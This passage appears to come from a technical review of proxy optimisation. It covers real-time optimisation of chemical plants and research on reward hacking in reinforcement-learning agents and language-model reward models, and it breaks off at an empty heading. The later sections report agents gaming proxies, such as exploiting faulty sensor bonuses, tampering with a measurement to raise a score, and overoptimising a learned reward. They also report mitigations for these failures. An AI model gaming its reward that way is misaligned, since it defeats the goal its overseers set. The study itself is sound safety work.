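Forbes and Marlin proposed a test for whether a model is good enough for this purpose. A model is adequate for an RTO scheme if the scheme can settle at the plant's true optimum (quoted in Marchetti, François and colleagues, *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, 2016). This means that if the plant were already running at its best set points, the next cycle would leave them unchanged.

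The feed-rate model fails because it leads the optimiser away from the true optimum, a feed rate of 6. Measured revenue at that rate is 84, which gives a fitted θ of 17. The optimiser then raises the feed rate to 9, where profit is only 27.

del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization*, describe the condition more loosely, as requiring that the optima of model and plant coincide for at least one set of parameter values. The feed-rate model passes this version, since a θ of 14 puts its optimum at 6. But with that θ it predicts revenue of 66 where the plant earns 84, so no fitting routine would choose it. The condition therefore has to cover the fitting as well as the model.

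The general reason, according to the conference abstract *Model Adequacy for Real-Time Optimization*, is that fitting minimises the error in the predicted measurements, and that error may have little to do with the slopes that determine the optimum. With a structurally wrong model, whether the cycles settle, and where, "becomes anyone's guess". The abstract also argues that such models generally have too few adjustable parameters to fit the measurements and match the optimum at once. Engineers usually check a model by how well it predicts past measurements, which cannot show whether the model is adequate for optimisation.

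### The Williams-Otto reactor

Researchers often test RTO methods on a simulated reactor known as the Williams-Otto reactor. It takes in two chemicals, A and B, and the controller sets the flow of B and the temperature. Three reactions take place:

- A + B → C
- B + C → P + E
- C + P → G

P and E are the products, and G is a by-product (the letter has nothing to do with the goal here). In the pricing that del Rio Chanona and colleagues use, P is worth about fifty times as much as the same mass of E. The model that the controller receives has only two reactions and omits C:

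- A + 2B → P + E
- A + B + P → G

The intermediate C helps to make P but also destroys it, so the best temperature depends partly on how much C the reactor contains. The model can have the correct rates for its two reactions at one temperature and still predict incorrectly what happens at another.

Pannocchia (2021), in *4.2 Steady-State Real-Time Optimization*, a lecture for doctoral students, compares the model's optimum with the true one. Applying the model's set points to the simulated plant without refitting the model earns a profit of 151.3, which is 22% below the best possible profit of 193.2. Marchetti and colleagues report that two-step real-time optimisation still fails to reach the optimum after the model's reaction rates are adjusted, even though the adjusted model predicts the concentrations very well. They give no figure for the remaining loss.

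### Modifier adaptation

Modifier adaptation corrects the optimisation problem directly and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It can do this because an optimum depends on only a few local properties of the plant, namely the slope of profit and the value and slope of each constrained quantity.

Let J(u) be the profit that the model predicts at set point u, and let h(u) be a limited quantity minus its limit, so that the plant must keep h at or below zero. A subscript p marks the plant's own values. In cycle k, at set point uₖ, the method works as follows:

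1. Run the plant at uₖ until it is steady, and measure profit and every limited quantity.
2. Estimate the plant's slopes at uₖ, usually by making small test moves.
3. Calculate three corrections: the error in the limit's value, ε = hₚ(uₖ) − h(uₖ); the error in the limit's slope, λₕ = hₚ′(uₖ) − h′(uₖ); and the error in the profit's slope, λⱼ = Jₚ′(uₖ) − J′(uₖ).
4. Find the u* that maximises J(u) + λⱼu while keeping h(u) + ε + λₕ(u − uₖ) at or below zero.
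5. Move a fraction K of the way from uₖ to u*, and start again.

Adding a constant to every predicted profit does not change which set point has the highest profit, so the value of profit needs no correction. An error in the value of a limit does need correcting, because it puts the limit in the wrong place.

Suppose the feed-rate plant is at 8, where two-step RTO left it, and θ now stays at 16. The model predicts a slope of zero, but test moves show that profit falls by 4 per extra unit of feed. The slope correction is therefore −4, and the corrected model has its optimum at 4. If K is 0.5, the plant moves halfway, to 6. The correction there is −2 and the corrected model also peaks at 6, so the plant stays at 6, its true optimum. The uncorrected model still predicts a profit of 30 there, although the plant earns 36.

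The later paper *Modifier Adaptation as a Feedback Control Scheme* (Marchetti, de Avila Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) shows that the method amounts to feedback. Just as a temperature loop removes the difference between a reading and a set point, modifier adaptation removes the difference between the plant's state and the conditions for an optimum. The paper concludes that the model's accuracy matters little. The model does need the right curvature at the plant's optimum, so that the corrected model has a peak there and not a valley. An engineer can ensure this without knowing where the optimum is, by using a model in which profit curves downwards everywhere and the quantities subject to limits curve upwards.

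Mandur and Budman object that a model which keeps mispredicting the measurements is a poor guide to anything except the optimum. In biological processes, for example, operators may also need the model to predict how much of a toxic by-product will build up.

Many plants can use a simpler version, constraint adaptation, which corrects only the values of the limits and requires no test moves. This version is enough when the limits alone determine the best operating point. According to the 2020 paper, most of the potential gain in many industrial processes comes from running at the right limits. In del Rio Chanona and colleagues' version of the Williams-Otto problem, for example, the controller has two set points, and the optimum lies where two limits meet.

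### What happens before it settles

In their main theorem, Marchetti and colleagues prove that if modifier adaptation settles at a point, and the plant's slopes are known exactly, that point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of the plant (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions). The plant is within its limits there, and profit does not slope upward in any permitted direction. There may still be a better optimum elsewhere.

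The theorem does not guarantee that the method settles. If the feed-rate plant moves all the way to u* in each cycle, it alternates between 8 and 4 indefinitely. Moving halfway makes it settle, but an engineer who doesn't know the plant's true curvature has to choose the fraction cautiously or by trial and error.

Modifier adaptation also doesn't guarantee that the plant stays within its limits during the search. Pannocchia lists meeting constraints during the cycles among the advantages of RTO, but Marchetti and colleagues say that the set points tried before the method settles may violate them. The Williams-Otto simulations support Marchetti and colleagues. In these, del Rio Chanona and colleagues used an advanced version of modifier adaptation that takes its corrections from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that interpolates between measurements and estimates its own uncertainty.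 Over thirty runs with different random noise, it came close to the optimum within 7 to 11 cycles but broke the limits several times on the way.

Their version also uses a trust region, which restricts the size of each move and shrinks when a prediction turns out badly. If a move breaks a strict limit, the controller returns the plant to the previous set point. This keeps the plant from staying in a bad state, but the controller can reject the move only after the plant has entered that state.

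In *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes*, Bunin, François and Bonvin (2013) work out how to guarantee that a plant never crosses a limit. The plant must start inside all its limits, and the engineer must know the exact current value of each limited quantity and the most it could change for each unit of change in a set point. Suppose a reactor's hottest point is 10 °C below its limit and could rise by at most 2.5 °C for each degree added to the set point. A move of just under 4 °C is then safe. If the hottest point actually rises by only 1 °C per degree, about 6 °C of room remains, and the next safe move is just under 2.4 °C. After five such moves, the hottest point is still about 0.8 °C below its limit. The plant never crosses the limit but approaches it more and more slowly, and Marchetti and colleagues say that the method often takes too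 long for that reason.

### Noise in measured slopes

Modifier adaptation needs accurate slopes rather than an accurate model. No instrument measures a slope directly, so an engineer has to estimate it by comparing measurements at different set points. The simplest method is to run the plant at u and then at u + Δ, and divide the difference in measured profit by Δ.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in one measurement of profit. The difference between two independent measurements has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and dividing by the test step Δ gives a noise error of √2 σ/Δ. A larger step reduces this error, but the slope itself changes along the way. If L is the fastest rate at which the slope changes per unit of set point, this curvature adds an error of up to LΔ/2. The total is about

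√2 σ/Δ + LΔ/2

To find the best step, set the derivative of this total with respect to Δ to zero:

−√2 σ/Δ² + L/2 = 0, which gives Δ = √(2√2 σ/L)

The total adds a typical noise error to a worst-case curvature error, so it is only a guide. Marchetti and colleagues give a stricter bound for noise that stays within a known range. For one set point, their bound has the same form, with the width of that range in place of √2 σ.

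In the reactor whose best temperature is 352 °C, running x degrees off costs €x² an hour. Each degree of temperature therefore changes the slope of profit by €2 an hour per degree, so L is 2. If measured profit has a standard deviation of €20 an hour, the best test step is 5.3 °C.

| Test step | Error from noise | Error from curvature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 28.3 | 1.0 | 29.3 |
| 5.3 °C | 5.3 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
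| 20 °C | 1.4 | 20.0 | 21.4 |

The errors are in euros an hour per degree. With the best test step, a total error of 10.6 could leave the controller about 5.3 °C from the optimum, which would cost about €28 an hour. In general, when L is the curvature at the optimum, a slope error of this size at the best test step causes a loss of √2 σ. If the controller moves only part of the way in each cycle, it averages some of the noise over several cycles, but the curvature error remains.

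Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error in a slope estimate less than the error in the readings. Averaging sixteen independent measurements at each set point cuts σ to a quarter but only halves the smallest total error in the slope, which is proportional to the square root of σ. Measuring on both sides of the current set point removes most of the curvature error but needs twice as many test moves.

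These moves take time because the plant has to settle after each one. A plant with four set points and a settling time of six hours needs 30 hours for five measurements, one at the current point and one after a test move of each set point. Most of the case studies that Marchetti and colleagues list have fewer than five set points. Only five of the studies used real equipment, four of them in a laboratory.

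The controller can estimate slopes from set points it has already tried, instead of making test moves. But as it settles, those points get closer together, so Δ shrinks and the noise error grows. Some versions of the method therefore force each new set point to stay some distance from the previous ones, which means accepting a lower predicted profit to get more accurate slope estimates.

Noise also makes it harder to choose K. In a two-variable test problem, del Rio Chanona and colleagues ran ordinary modifier adaptation thirty times at each of three values of K. With K at 0.8, the controller moved quickly but then scattered widely around the optimum, and at 0.2 it scattered less but took much longer to get there. On the same problem, their Gaussian-process version sometimes got stuck at a poor set point if it simply chose the highest predicted profit. This happened only with noise, and was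 much less likely when the controller also favoured set points where its predictions were uncertain.

### Back-off from a limit

A controller with its setpoint exactly at a limit will exceed that limit about half the time if its sensor has symmetric noise. A back-off margin, which moves the setpoint inside the limit, makes this rarer.

Suppose a reactor must stay below 250 °C. The sensor's error is normal with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and the owner accepts exceeding the limit 5% of the time. A normal error exceeds its average by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the margin must be 1.645 × 1.5, or 2.47 °C. The controller therefore keeps the reading at 247.53 °C. If each degree is worth €200 an hour, the margin costs about €493 an hour.

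This calculation assumes that the sensor is right on average. If it reads 2 °C low, the true temperature averages 249.53 °C, only 0.47 °C below the limit. The plant then exceeds the limit about 38% of the time, although the readings look the same as before. If the engineer knew about this error, allowing for it would take a margin of 4.47 °C and cost about €893 an hour.

A more precise sensor can make a hidden bias more dangerous. If the standard deviation falls to 0.75 °C, the margin shrinks to 1.23 °C and the owner saves about €247 an hour. But if the new sensor also reads 2 °C low, the true temperature averages 0.77 °C above the limit, and the plant exceeds it about 85% of the time. An engineer should therefore check a sensor against an independent standard before reducing the margin.

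The optimiser's curse also affects limits, so a back-off calculated for a single reactor is too small for a controller that chooses among several. Suppose three reactors are equally hot, and the controller sends more feed to whichever shows the lowest temperature. By Smith and Winkler's figure for three options, the lowest reading is on average 0.85 standard deviations too low. With the original sensors, that is about 1.3 °C, or about half the margin.

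### Holding the right variable constant

Self-optimising control, an approach associated with the process-control researcher Sigurd Skogestad, keeps a plant close to its optimum without repeated optimisation. Engineers look for a variable whose best value hardly changes when conditions change, then use an ordinary feedback loop to hold it constant.

Suppose a reactor's feed quality deviates from normal by d. The best temperature is 340 + 4d °C, and running x degrees away from it costs x² euros an hour. If d rises to 3, the best temperature is 352 °C, so a control loop that holds 340 °C is 12 degrees off, which costs €144 an hour.

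The plant could instead hold the percentage of unreacted feed at the outlet. Suppose this is

z = 10 − 0.1(T − 340) + 0.35d

where T is the temperature. Holding z at 10% forces T to 340 + 3.5d, or 350.5 °C when d is 3. The temperature is only 1.5 °C off, and the loss falls to €2.25 an hour. The loop doesn't measure feed quality, but a change in quality alters z, and the loop responds by changing the temperature.

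A combination of measurements can do better. Marchetti and colleagues describe self-optimising control as using a model to find linear combinations of measurements that can stay constant despite uncertainty. Here the combination z + 0.0125(T − 340) has a best value of 10 whatever the feed quality, so holding it at 10 removes the loss.

Noise limits which variables are suitable. If the measurement of z has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the noise moves the temperature by about 1 °C, which costs about €1 an hour on average. If z changed by only 0.01 points per degree, the same noise would move the temperature by about 10 °C and cost about €100 an hour. A good variable must therefore respond strongly to the set point and have a stable best value.

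Self-optimising control reacts as fast as an ordinary loop and needs no test moves. Because the controller does not search for a higher score, it has less opportunity to exploit an error in the proxy. But engineers choose the controlled variable and its set point using a model and a list of expected disturbances. If the catalyst ages in a way that is not on the list, the best set point may drift while the loop holds the old one, so a plant may still need slower optimisation to update the set point.

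### Limits that nobody measures

The methods so far protect only quantities that someone measures or includes in a model. Modifier adaptation corrects a modelled limit by comparing the measured value of the limited quantity with its predicted value. Bunin and colleagues' safe steps require the exact distance to the limit, and back-off requires a reading that it can keep below the limit.

Several real limits may be unmeasured. Catalyst grains can fuse at a hot spot between two thermometers. Repeated heating and cooling, some of it caused by the test moves, can weaken metal. An impurity that no analyser detects can damage equipment further down the line. Test moves also miss slow catalyst damage, because each lasts only a few hours.

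Correcting the model can leave the owner worse off. In the earlier wear example, output equals the set point, and hidden wear makes profit fall above a set point of 6. Suppose a faulty model predicts that output peaks at a set point of 7. A controller that uses this model stops there, which happens to limit the wear, and the owner earns 4. Modifier adaptation would measure the true slope of output, correct the model and raise the set point to 10, where the owner loses 2.

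A fixed bound on the set point, which worked in the wear example, can still be used here. Marchetti and colleagues note that such bounds need no correction from measurements, because the set points are known exactly. Engineers must choose the bound using inspections, experience with similar plants and knowledge of the catalyst, because the controller's measurements contain no information about the damage.

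## Simulations in which the true goal is known

An experimenter who writes both the proxy and the goal for a simulated agent can count how often optimising the proxy does harm, and can test remedies on cases with a known answer. But the count could change a great deal if the experimenter made the proxy differ from the goal in another way.

### How often the goal falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, made such a count in small artificial worlds. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions. Some worlds were square grids that the agent crosses cell by cell, including a version with a cliff it can slip off. Others were branching trees, or sets of up to 512 states in which chance decides where each action leads.

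For each world, they drew two sets of rewards at random and used the first as the goal. The proxies were ten blends of the two sets, ranging from the goal itself to the unrelated second set. They controlled optimisation pressure by adding a bonus for acting randomly. The agent mostly ignores the proxy when the bonus is large and pursues it harder as the bonus shrinks. They also used a second method, which makes the better actions gradually more likely, to check that the results did not depend on the first.

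The size of the harm is the highest goal value at any level of pressure minus the goal value at full pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments this difference was above zero, so the goal value peaked and then fell. The falls were smaller when the agents gave less weight to later rewards.

The simulated rate of one fifth is not an estimate of how many industrial proxies will do harm. It counts falls of any size, and an engineer who chooses yield as a proxy makes different mistakes from a program that blends random numbers. The agents also had exact models of their worlds and received the proxy without noise, so the optimiser's curse contributed nothing to the figure.

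### Why it falls and when to stop

Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls with geometry. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later times counting for less. The proxy and the goal each assign a value to every entry in the list, so each defines a direction in which its total rises fastest. The angle θ between these directions measures how much the proxy and the goal differ. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces, because the agent has a limited total amount of time and can reach a state only through the states that lead to it.

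An optimiser that starts inside the solid can move straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the goal's is below 90°, the goal rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to slide along that face, at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The proxy still rises, at cos φ times its full rate, but the path may now be as much as φ + θ away from the goal's direction. If that sum is above 90°, the goal can fall. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the goal is more likely to fall as the pressure increases.

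The same geometry gives a rule for early stopping. The sum φ + θ is above 90° exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ, so the optimiser should stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance moved < sin θ × the full rate of gain

For example, if θ is 30°, the optimiser should stop when the proxy rises at less than half its full rate. Suppose the next face has a φ of 70°, so the proxy would rise at 34% of its full rate. If the goal's direction lies on the far side of the proxy's direction, it is 100° from the path, and the goal falls at 17% of its full rate. If it lies on the near side, it is 40° from the path, and the goal rises at 77% of its full rate. The rule stops the optimiser in both cases because it measures only the proxy and cannot tell them apart.

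In the simulations the rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The losses were smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend early stopping mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. An owner might accept such a loss to protect a reactor from overheating, but probably not to save some catalyst.

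The rule also needs an upper limit on θ, which the experimenters could calculate because they had written the goal. An owner would have to estimate it, perhaps by having experts judge the true value of some policies. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and performance on the goal can fall as far as it would without the rule.

### Hand-made proxies for realistic tasks

Random rewards show that the problem is widespread in principle, but designers' mistakes are more structured than random rewards. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built faulty proxies by hand for several tasks and sorted the faults into three types. Karwowski and colleagues report that most of these proxies led to reward hacking. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right quantities but weights them wrongly, as when a plant's objective counts only half the real cost of wear. In an ontological error,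 the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of journey time. In a scope error, the proxy covers too small an area or period, such as one reactor out of three.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reused several of these tasks to test the looser definition of reward hacking described earlier, which compares the optimised policy with a reference policy under which the proxy and the goal are correlated. Their realistic tasks were controlling a few autonomous cars among human drivers, setting restrictions in a pandemic, regulating a patient's blood glucose, and training a language model on a learned reward. They added a small grid world as an illustration.

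In the traffic task, the goal is a short total commuting time and the proxy uses average speed. When the cars drive much as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. In every task, the proxy and the goal were similarly correlated under the reference policy. The correlation no longer held when an agent optimised the proxy, and the goal was met less well than under the reference policy.

Their remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Language-model developers usually apply such a penalty to the probabilities of individual actions, but small differences in action can add up. Suppose a plant's operators nudge the temperature up and down equally often, while a controller makes nudges of the same size but slightly more of them upward. Each move looks ordinary, yet after a few hundred hours the reactor may be 20 °C hotter than it has ever been. Laidlaw and colleagues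 therefore apply the penalty to the occupancy measure, which includes the states the agent reaches. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

D = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1

where Q(x) is the share of time that the reference policy spends on each combination of state and action, and P(x) is the new policy's share. The sum is the one inside the logarithm of the order-2 Rényi divergence, so rare events that become much more common are expensive.

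Agents did better on the true goal with the occupancy penalty than with the action penalty in every environment. In some environments, Laidlaw and colleagues had trouble finding an action penalty strength that both prevented hacking and allowed a worthwhile improvement over the reference policy.

### Training against the worst plausible proxy

The occupancy penalty still relies on one proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward function whose correlation with the given proxy is r under the reference policy. They train the agent to maximise its worst-case performance across these functions, since any of them could be the true goal.

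The worst case has an exact formula. Let g be the amount by which the new policy raises the average proxy, and measure gains in both proxy and goal in standard deviations under the reference policy. The worst possible gain in the goal is then

r g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²)

The first term comes from the part of the goal that follows the proxy. The second term is the size of the worst-case loss from the rest of the goal, which is unrelated to the proxy. In the worst case, the losses fall where the new policy spends more time than the reference policy did.

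For example, suppose r is 0.9 and the controller raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If it does this with the smallest possible change in behaviour, D is 1 and the goal gains at least 0.9. If D is 2, the guaranteed gain is 0.46. If D is 10, the goal could fall by 0.41, even though the proxy rises by the same amount in all three cases.

The formula applies only if the new policy stays within states and actions that the reference policy also uses. In the earlier wear example, a controller that moves to a set point of 10 has left the operators' range, so the formula does not guarantee that profit will rise as much as output, even though r is exactly 1 and the second term disappears.

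Liu and colleagues tested the method on four realistic tasks from Laidlaw and colleagues and on a grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. The table compares the method with the occupancy penalty. Higher values are better. The scale of the goal differs between tasks, and the glucose goal is in thousands. The worst cases are in standard deviations and exclude states that the reference policy never visited.

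| Task | Goal: reference policy | Goal: occupancy penalty | Goal: worst-case training | Worst case: occupancy penalty | Worst case: worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

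Worst-case training improved the worst case in all five tasks, but it achieved a lower true reward than the occupancy penalty in three of them (traffic, tomatoes and the language model). The comparison slightly favours the occupancy penalty, because its strength was set to the value that gave the best true reward, which nobody could measure in practice.

Worst-case training did better on the true goal in two tasks, but the worst-case objective may not be the reason. Both methods use a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state, and Liu and colleagues trained this network more thoroughly in their worst-case method. When they gave the occupancy penalty the same extra training, it scored −11.1 in the pandemic task and −48.3 in the glucose task, almost the same as the worst-case method.

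A policy that copied the reference policy would have a worst-case score of zero, because it would have no proxy gain and no divergence. Agents given worst-case training scored below zero in every task, so they did worse than their training objective allows. The formula also does not rule out that they are worse than the reference policy. Scores such as −268 standard deviations suggest that the set of possible goals includes some that no owner would have.

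Liu and colleagues therefore tried a narrower set in the traffic and pandemic tasks. They assumed that the goal was a weighted sum of known quantities, such as the cars' speed, their acceleration and the gaps between them. Agents trained on this assumption had positive worst cases, 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But the training used only the quantities in the proxy. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the worst cases with the quantities in the true goal, the values fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee therefore depended on having the right list of quantities, and an owner who has failed to model a harmful effect has the wrong list.

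The method also needs a value for r. When r is unknown, Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, because values of 0.3 to 0.4 made the agents more robust in the traffic and tomato tasks. But in their own results, the agent with r set to 0.3 scored −19.3 in the pandemic task and −118 in the glucose task, far worse than the reference policies' −12.0 and −79.7. In the traffic task, only 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy, out of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Liu and colleagues also suggest estimating r from a sample in which someone has measured the true reward. For a plant, this would mean inspecting the equipment at a range of ordinary operating points.

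### Screening what an agent learns

Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour can block real improvements as well as harmful behaviour. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) instead check each new piece of experience before the agent learns from it. They cite Pan and colleagues' finding that reward hacking can become more common as models grow more complex, which would make such a check more valuable for more capable agents.

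The agent keeps records of what it did, what reward it observed and what happened next. When the reward in a new record differs enough from the agent's prediction, the method works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the agent. Train one with the new record and the other without it, for the same number of steps.
2. Simulate the behaviour of both copies, and score it with the agent's current estimate of value, which comes from earlier rewards.
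3. Keep the record if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise discard it and restart the task.

Opryshko and colleagues tested this in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. Two of the robot tasks imitate faulty sensors. A four-legged robot earns a false bonus when it moves forward fast and hits the ground hard, as if its motion sensor had overloaded. A running robot earns one when it moves fast with its front end low, as if its optical sensor had failed. In the third, a robot arm can trigger a hidden button worth 50 points by staying in one small region for 15 frames.

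Ordinary agents learned to collect the false rewards. In all seven tasks, agents with the check did about as well on the true goal, averaged over ten runs, as agents trained directly on it. In the robot tasks, agents with the check also did much better than agents that stopped learning after their initial training, so the check still allowed useful learning.

The agents had help that a plant might not be able to provide. They started with records that contained no hacking. For the robots, these came from random movements, which rarely triggered the false bonuses. For the grid worlds, the experimenters collected them in a version where hacking was impossible. The main tests also used the true rules of the simulated world to predict what each copy would do. In one grid world, stepping into a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, and the experimenters gave the scoring step a model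 of the world without this illusion. This removed much of the difficulty of sensor tampering, since a plant's model usually comes from the same sensors that the controller might influence. The agents could also restart whenever the check rejected a record, which a plant cannot do.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimate of value is always within ε of the truth, the check rejects any record that would lower the true value by more than 2ε. If the estimate is accurate to within €50 an hour, one accepted record could cost up to €100 an hour. This limit applies to each record separately, so small losses could add up.

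The check also keeps a record when the two scores are equal. Suppose a controller discovers that cooling the analyser's sample line raises the measured yield. If its old estimate neither rewards nor penalises cooling the line, the two copies get the same score and the controller learns the trick. A separate problem is that the estimate may leave out harmful effects. A controller whose estimate is based only on yield would accept running hotter, however much this wore out the catalyst.

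*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) examines random error in the reward. The method gives a reward less weight when several estimates of its long-term value disagree, or when raters disagree about the reward itself. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents, and almost no safety violations with 10% to 30% noise in the ratings. The raters were three simulated annotators, and the method assumes that the proxy's error is large only where there is disagreement. It would not detect the error of an analyser that always reads 1.5 points high, or of raters who all overlook the same drawback, because these errors cause no disagreement.

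### When noise favours the simpler plant method

The agents in these studies learn by trial and error, while real-time optimization (RTO) calculates set points from a model of the plant. Mendoza, Graciano and colleagues (2016) write in *Assessing the reliability of different real‐time optimization methodologies* that comparisons of RTO methods usually simulate only a few operating conditions, often just one, and then draw general conclusions. They ran a Monte Carlo study, which repeats a simulation many times with randomly drawn conditions, and varied the measurement noise, the mismatch between the plant and its model, and the disturbances.

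They compared two-step RTO with three methods that use measured slopes: modifier adaptation, the related ISOPE (integrated system optimisation and parameter estimation), and an algorithm based on Bunin and colleagues' conditions for staying within limits.

Two-step RTO was reasonably reliable when the model was flexible enough to reproduce the plant's behaviour near its current operating point, the fitting method suited the noise, and there was a way to make the plant's measurements more informative. Mendoza and colleagues advise considering a slope-based method only when the model is clearly wrong, the predicted optimum is far enough from the real one, and the noise is low.

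The earlier feed-rate example shows why both the distance and the noise matter. Two-step RTO settled there at €400 an hour below the best possible profit. If measured profit has a noise standard deviation of €20 an hour, the slope error costs about €28 an hour, so correcting the model is clearly worthwhile. That cost grows in proportion to the noise, so at €300 it is about €424, more than the €400 loss the correction was meant to remove. If the model error cost a plant only €20 an hour, the plant would gain nothing from the correction even at the lower noise level. Including the cost of the test moves, which these figures omit, would make the case for the simpler method somewhat stronger.

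This is useful evidence for an owner because the theorem that favours modifier adaptation assumes exact slopes, and a noisy plant doesn't have them.

### Models that judge their own policies

A simulation can also test a method of measuring gains. For example, an engineer might fit a model to a plant's records, use it to find better settings, and then use a fitted model to predict how much better they are. Bastani and colleagues (2026) searched the past decade of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that reported gains from data-driven decisions. In 53 of them, the gain was estimated from a fitted model's predictions. That method could not confirm the gains, though they may have been real.

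Bastani and colleagues tested the usual method on a simulated version of refugee matching, in which an algorithm assigns refugees to cities with limited places so that as many as possible find work. They made the data resemble the real problem but arranged it so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The method still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching, which used the same kind of method, range from 22% to 75%. A version that refits the model to resampled data also estimated substantial gains, and these were stable, so a stability check would not have revealed the error.

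Defenders of the method usually argued that their model was accurate on data not used to fit it, that the historical decisions were random, that the type of model could represent the truth, or that they had chosen the policy on one half of the data and evaluated it on the other. Bastani and colleagues prove that even if all four are true, the reported gain can be arbitrarily large when there is no real gain.

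A plant with two feeds shows how this can happen. Suppose the poor feed always yields 80% and the good feed 90%, whichever of two settings the operators choose. The operators use setting A almost always, and pick setting B at random 1% of the time. There are 2,000 records for each feed, and the engineer splits them so that each half has 990 records at A and 10 at B. To avoid overreacting to small samples, the model pulls each estimate towards the plant's average of 85%, as if it had ten extra records with that yield. On average, it predicts:

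| Feed | Setting A | Setting B | True yield at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 80.05% | 82.5% | 80% |
| Good | 89.95% | 87.5% | 90% |

The optimiser chooses B for the poor feed and A for the good one. The engineer then fits a second model to the other half of the records to check the result. That model makes the same predictions on average, so it predicts a gain of about 1.2 points across both feeds, although the true gain is zero.

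The model is accurate by the usual test because 99% of the held-out records are at setting A, where it is only 0.05 points off. Its large errors are at setting B, which the old policy hardly used and the new policy uses for every batch of poor feed. Splitting the data removes errors that differ between the two halves, such as those from a lucky run of readings. It does not remove the error that arises because both models pull their estimates towards the same average. The optimiser chooses B only for the feed where this error makes B look better, which produces a false gain.

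Sample splitting worked for the two settings in the earlier example because the engineer compared plain averages, which were unbiased at each setting. It can work here too if the engineer uses only the actual records. The ten held-out batches of poor feed at setting B will then average about 80% and show no gain. The weighted test described earlier does the same for more complicated policies. However, these averages are noisy. If single readings have a standard deviation of two points, the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.6, and with more settings there would be even fewer records for each. Analysts turn to models partly because of this noise and partly because many historical decisions were not random.

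An engineer who uses the RTO's own model to estimate the savings from new set points takes the same risk. The predicted saving may be real, but the engineer cannot confirm it with that model or with another that has the same faults.

Before releasing their study, Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the researchers behind two of the published refugee-matching estimates. One group, Bansak and colleagues, replied in 2026 with new estimates that do not depend on a fitted model. Bastani and colleagues accept that these estimates rigorously establish a gain. Refugee matching may therefore work well, even though the original method would have produced a large estimated gain whether or not the matching worked.

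## Experiments with language models and learned scores

In the simulations, the experimenters defined both the goal and the proxy. Developers of language models cannot write down what makes an answer good, so they use the score of a reward model as the proxy, usually one trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Asking people to judge every optimised answer would be expensive, so most of the experiments below use a stand-in for the goal, such as a larger reward model or test questions not used in the optimisation.

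### A larger model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the goal. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.

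They then optimised against each proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a question and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence from the original policy, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in the gold score followed these curves:

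best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast it fades. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the gold score would peak with about 150 answers per question. With about 24 million answers, the chosen one would be no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

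Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict the peak. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

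Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain why the gold score fell, because under such noise the true value keeps rising with the proxy. The proxies' errors must have had another distribution, or one of the other Goodhart mechanisms must have been at work. The experiment also cannot detect errors that the proxies share with the gold scorer, which is itself an imperfect imitation of people. If both overrated long answers, for example, longer answers would count as a gain.

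### How much more data buys

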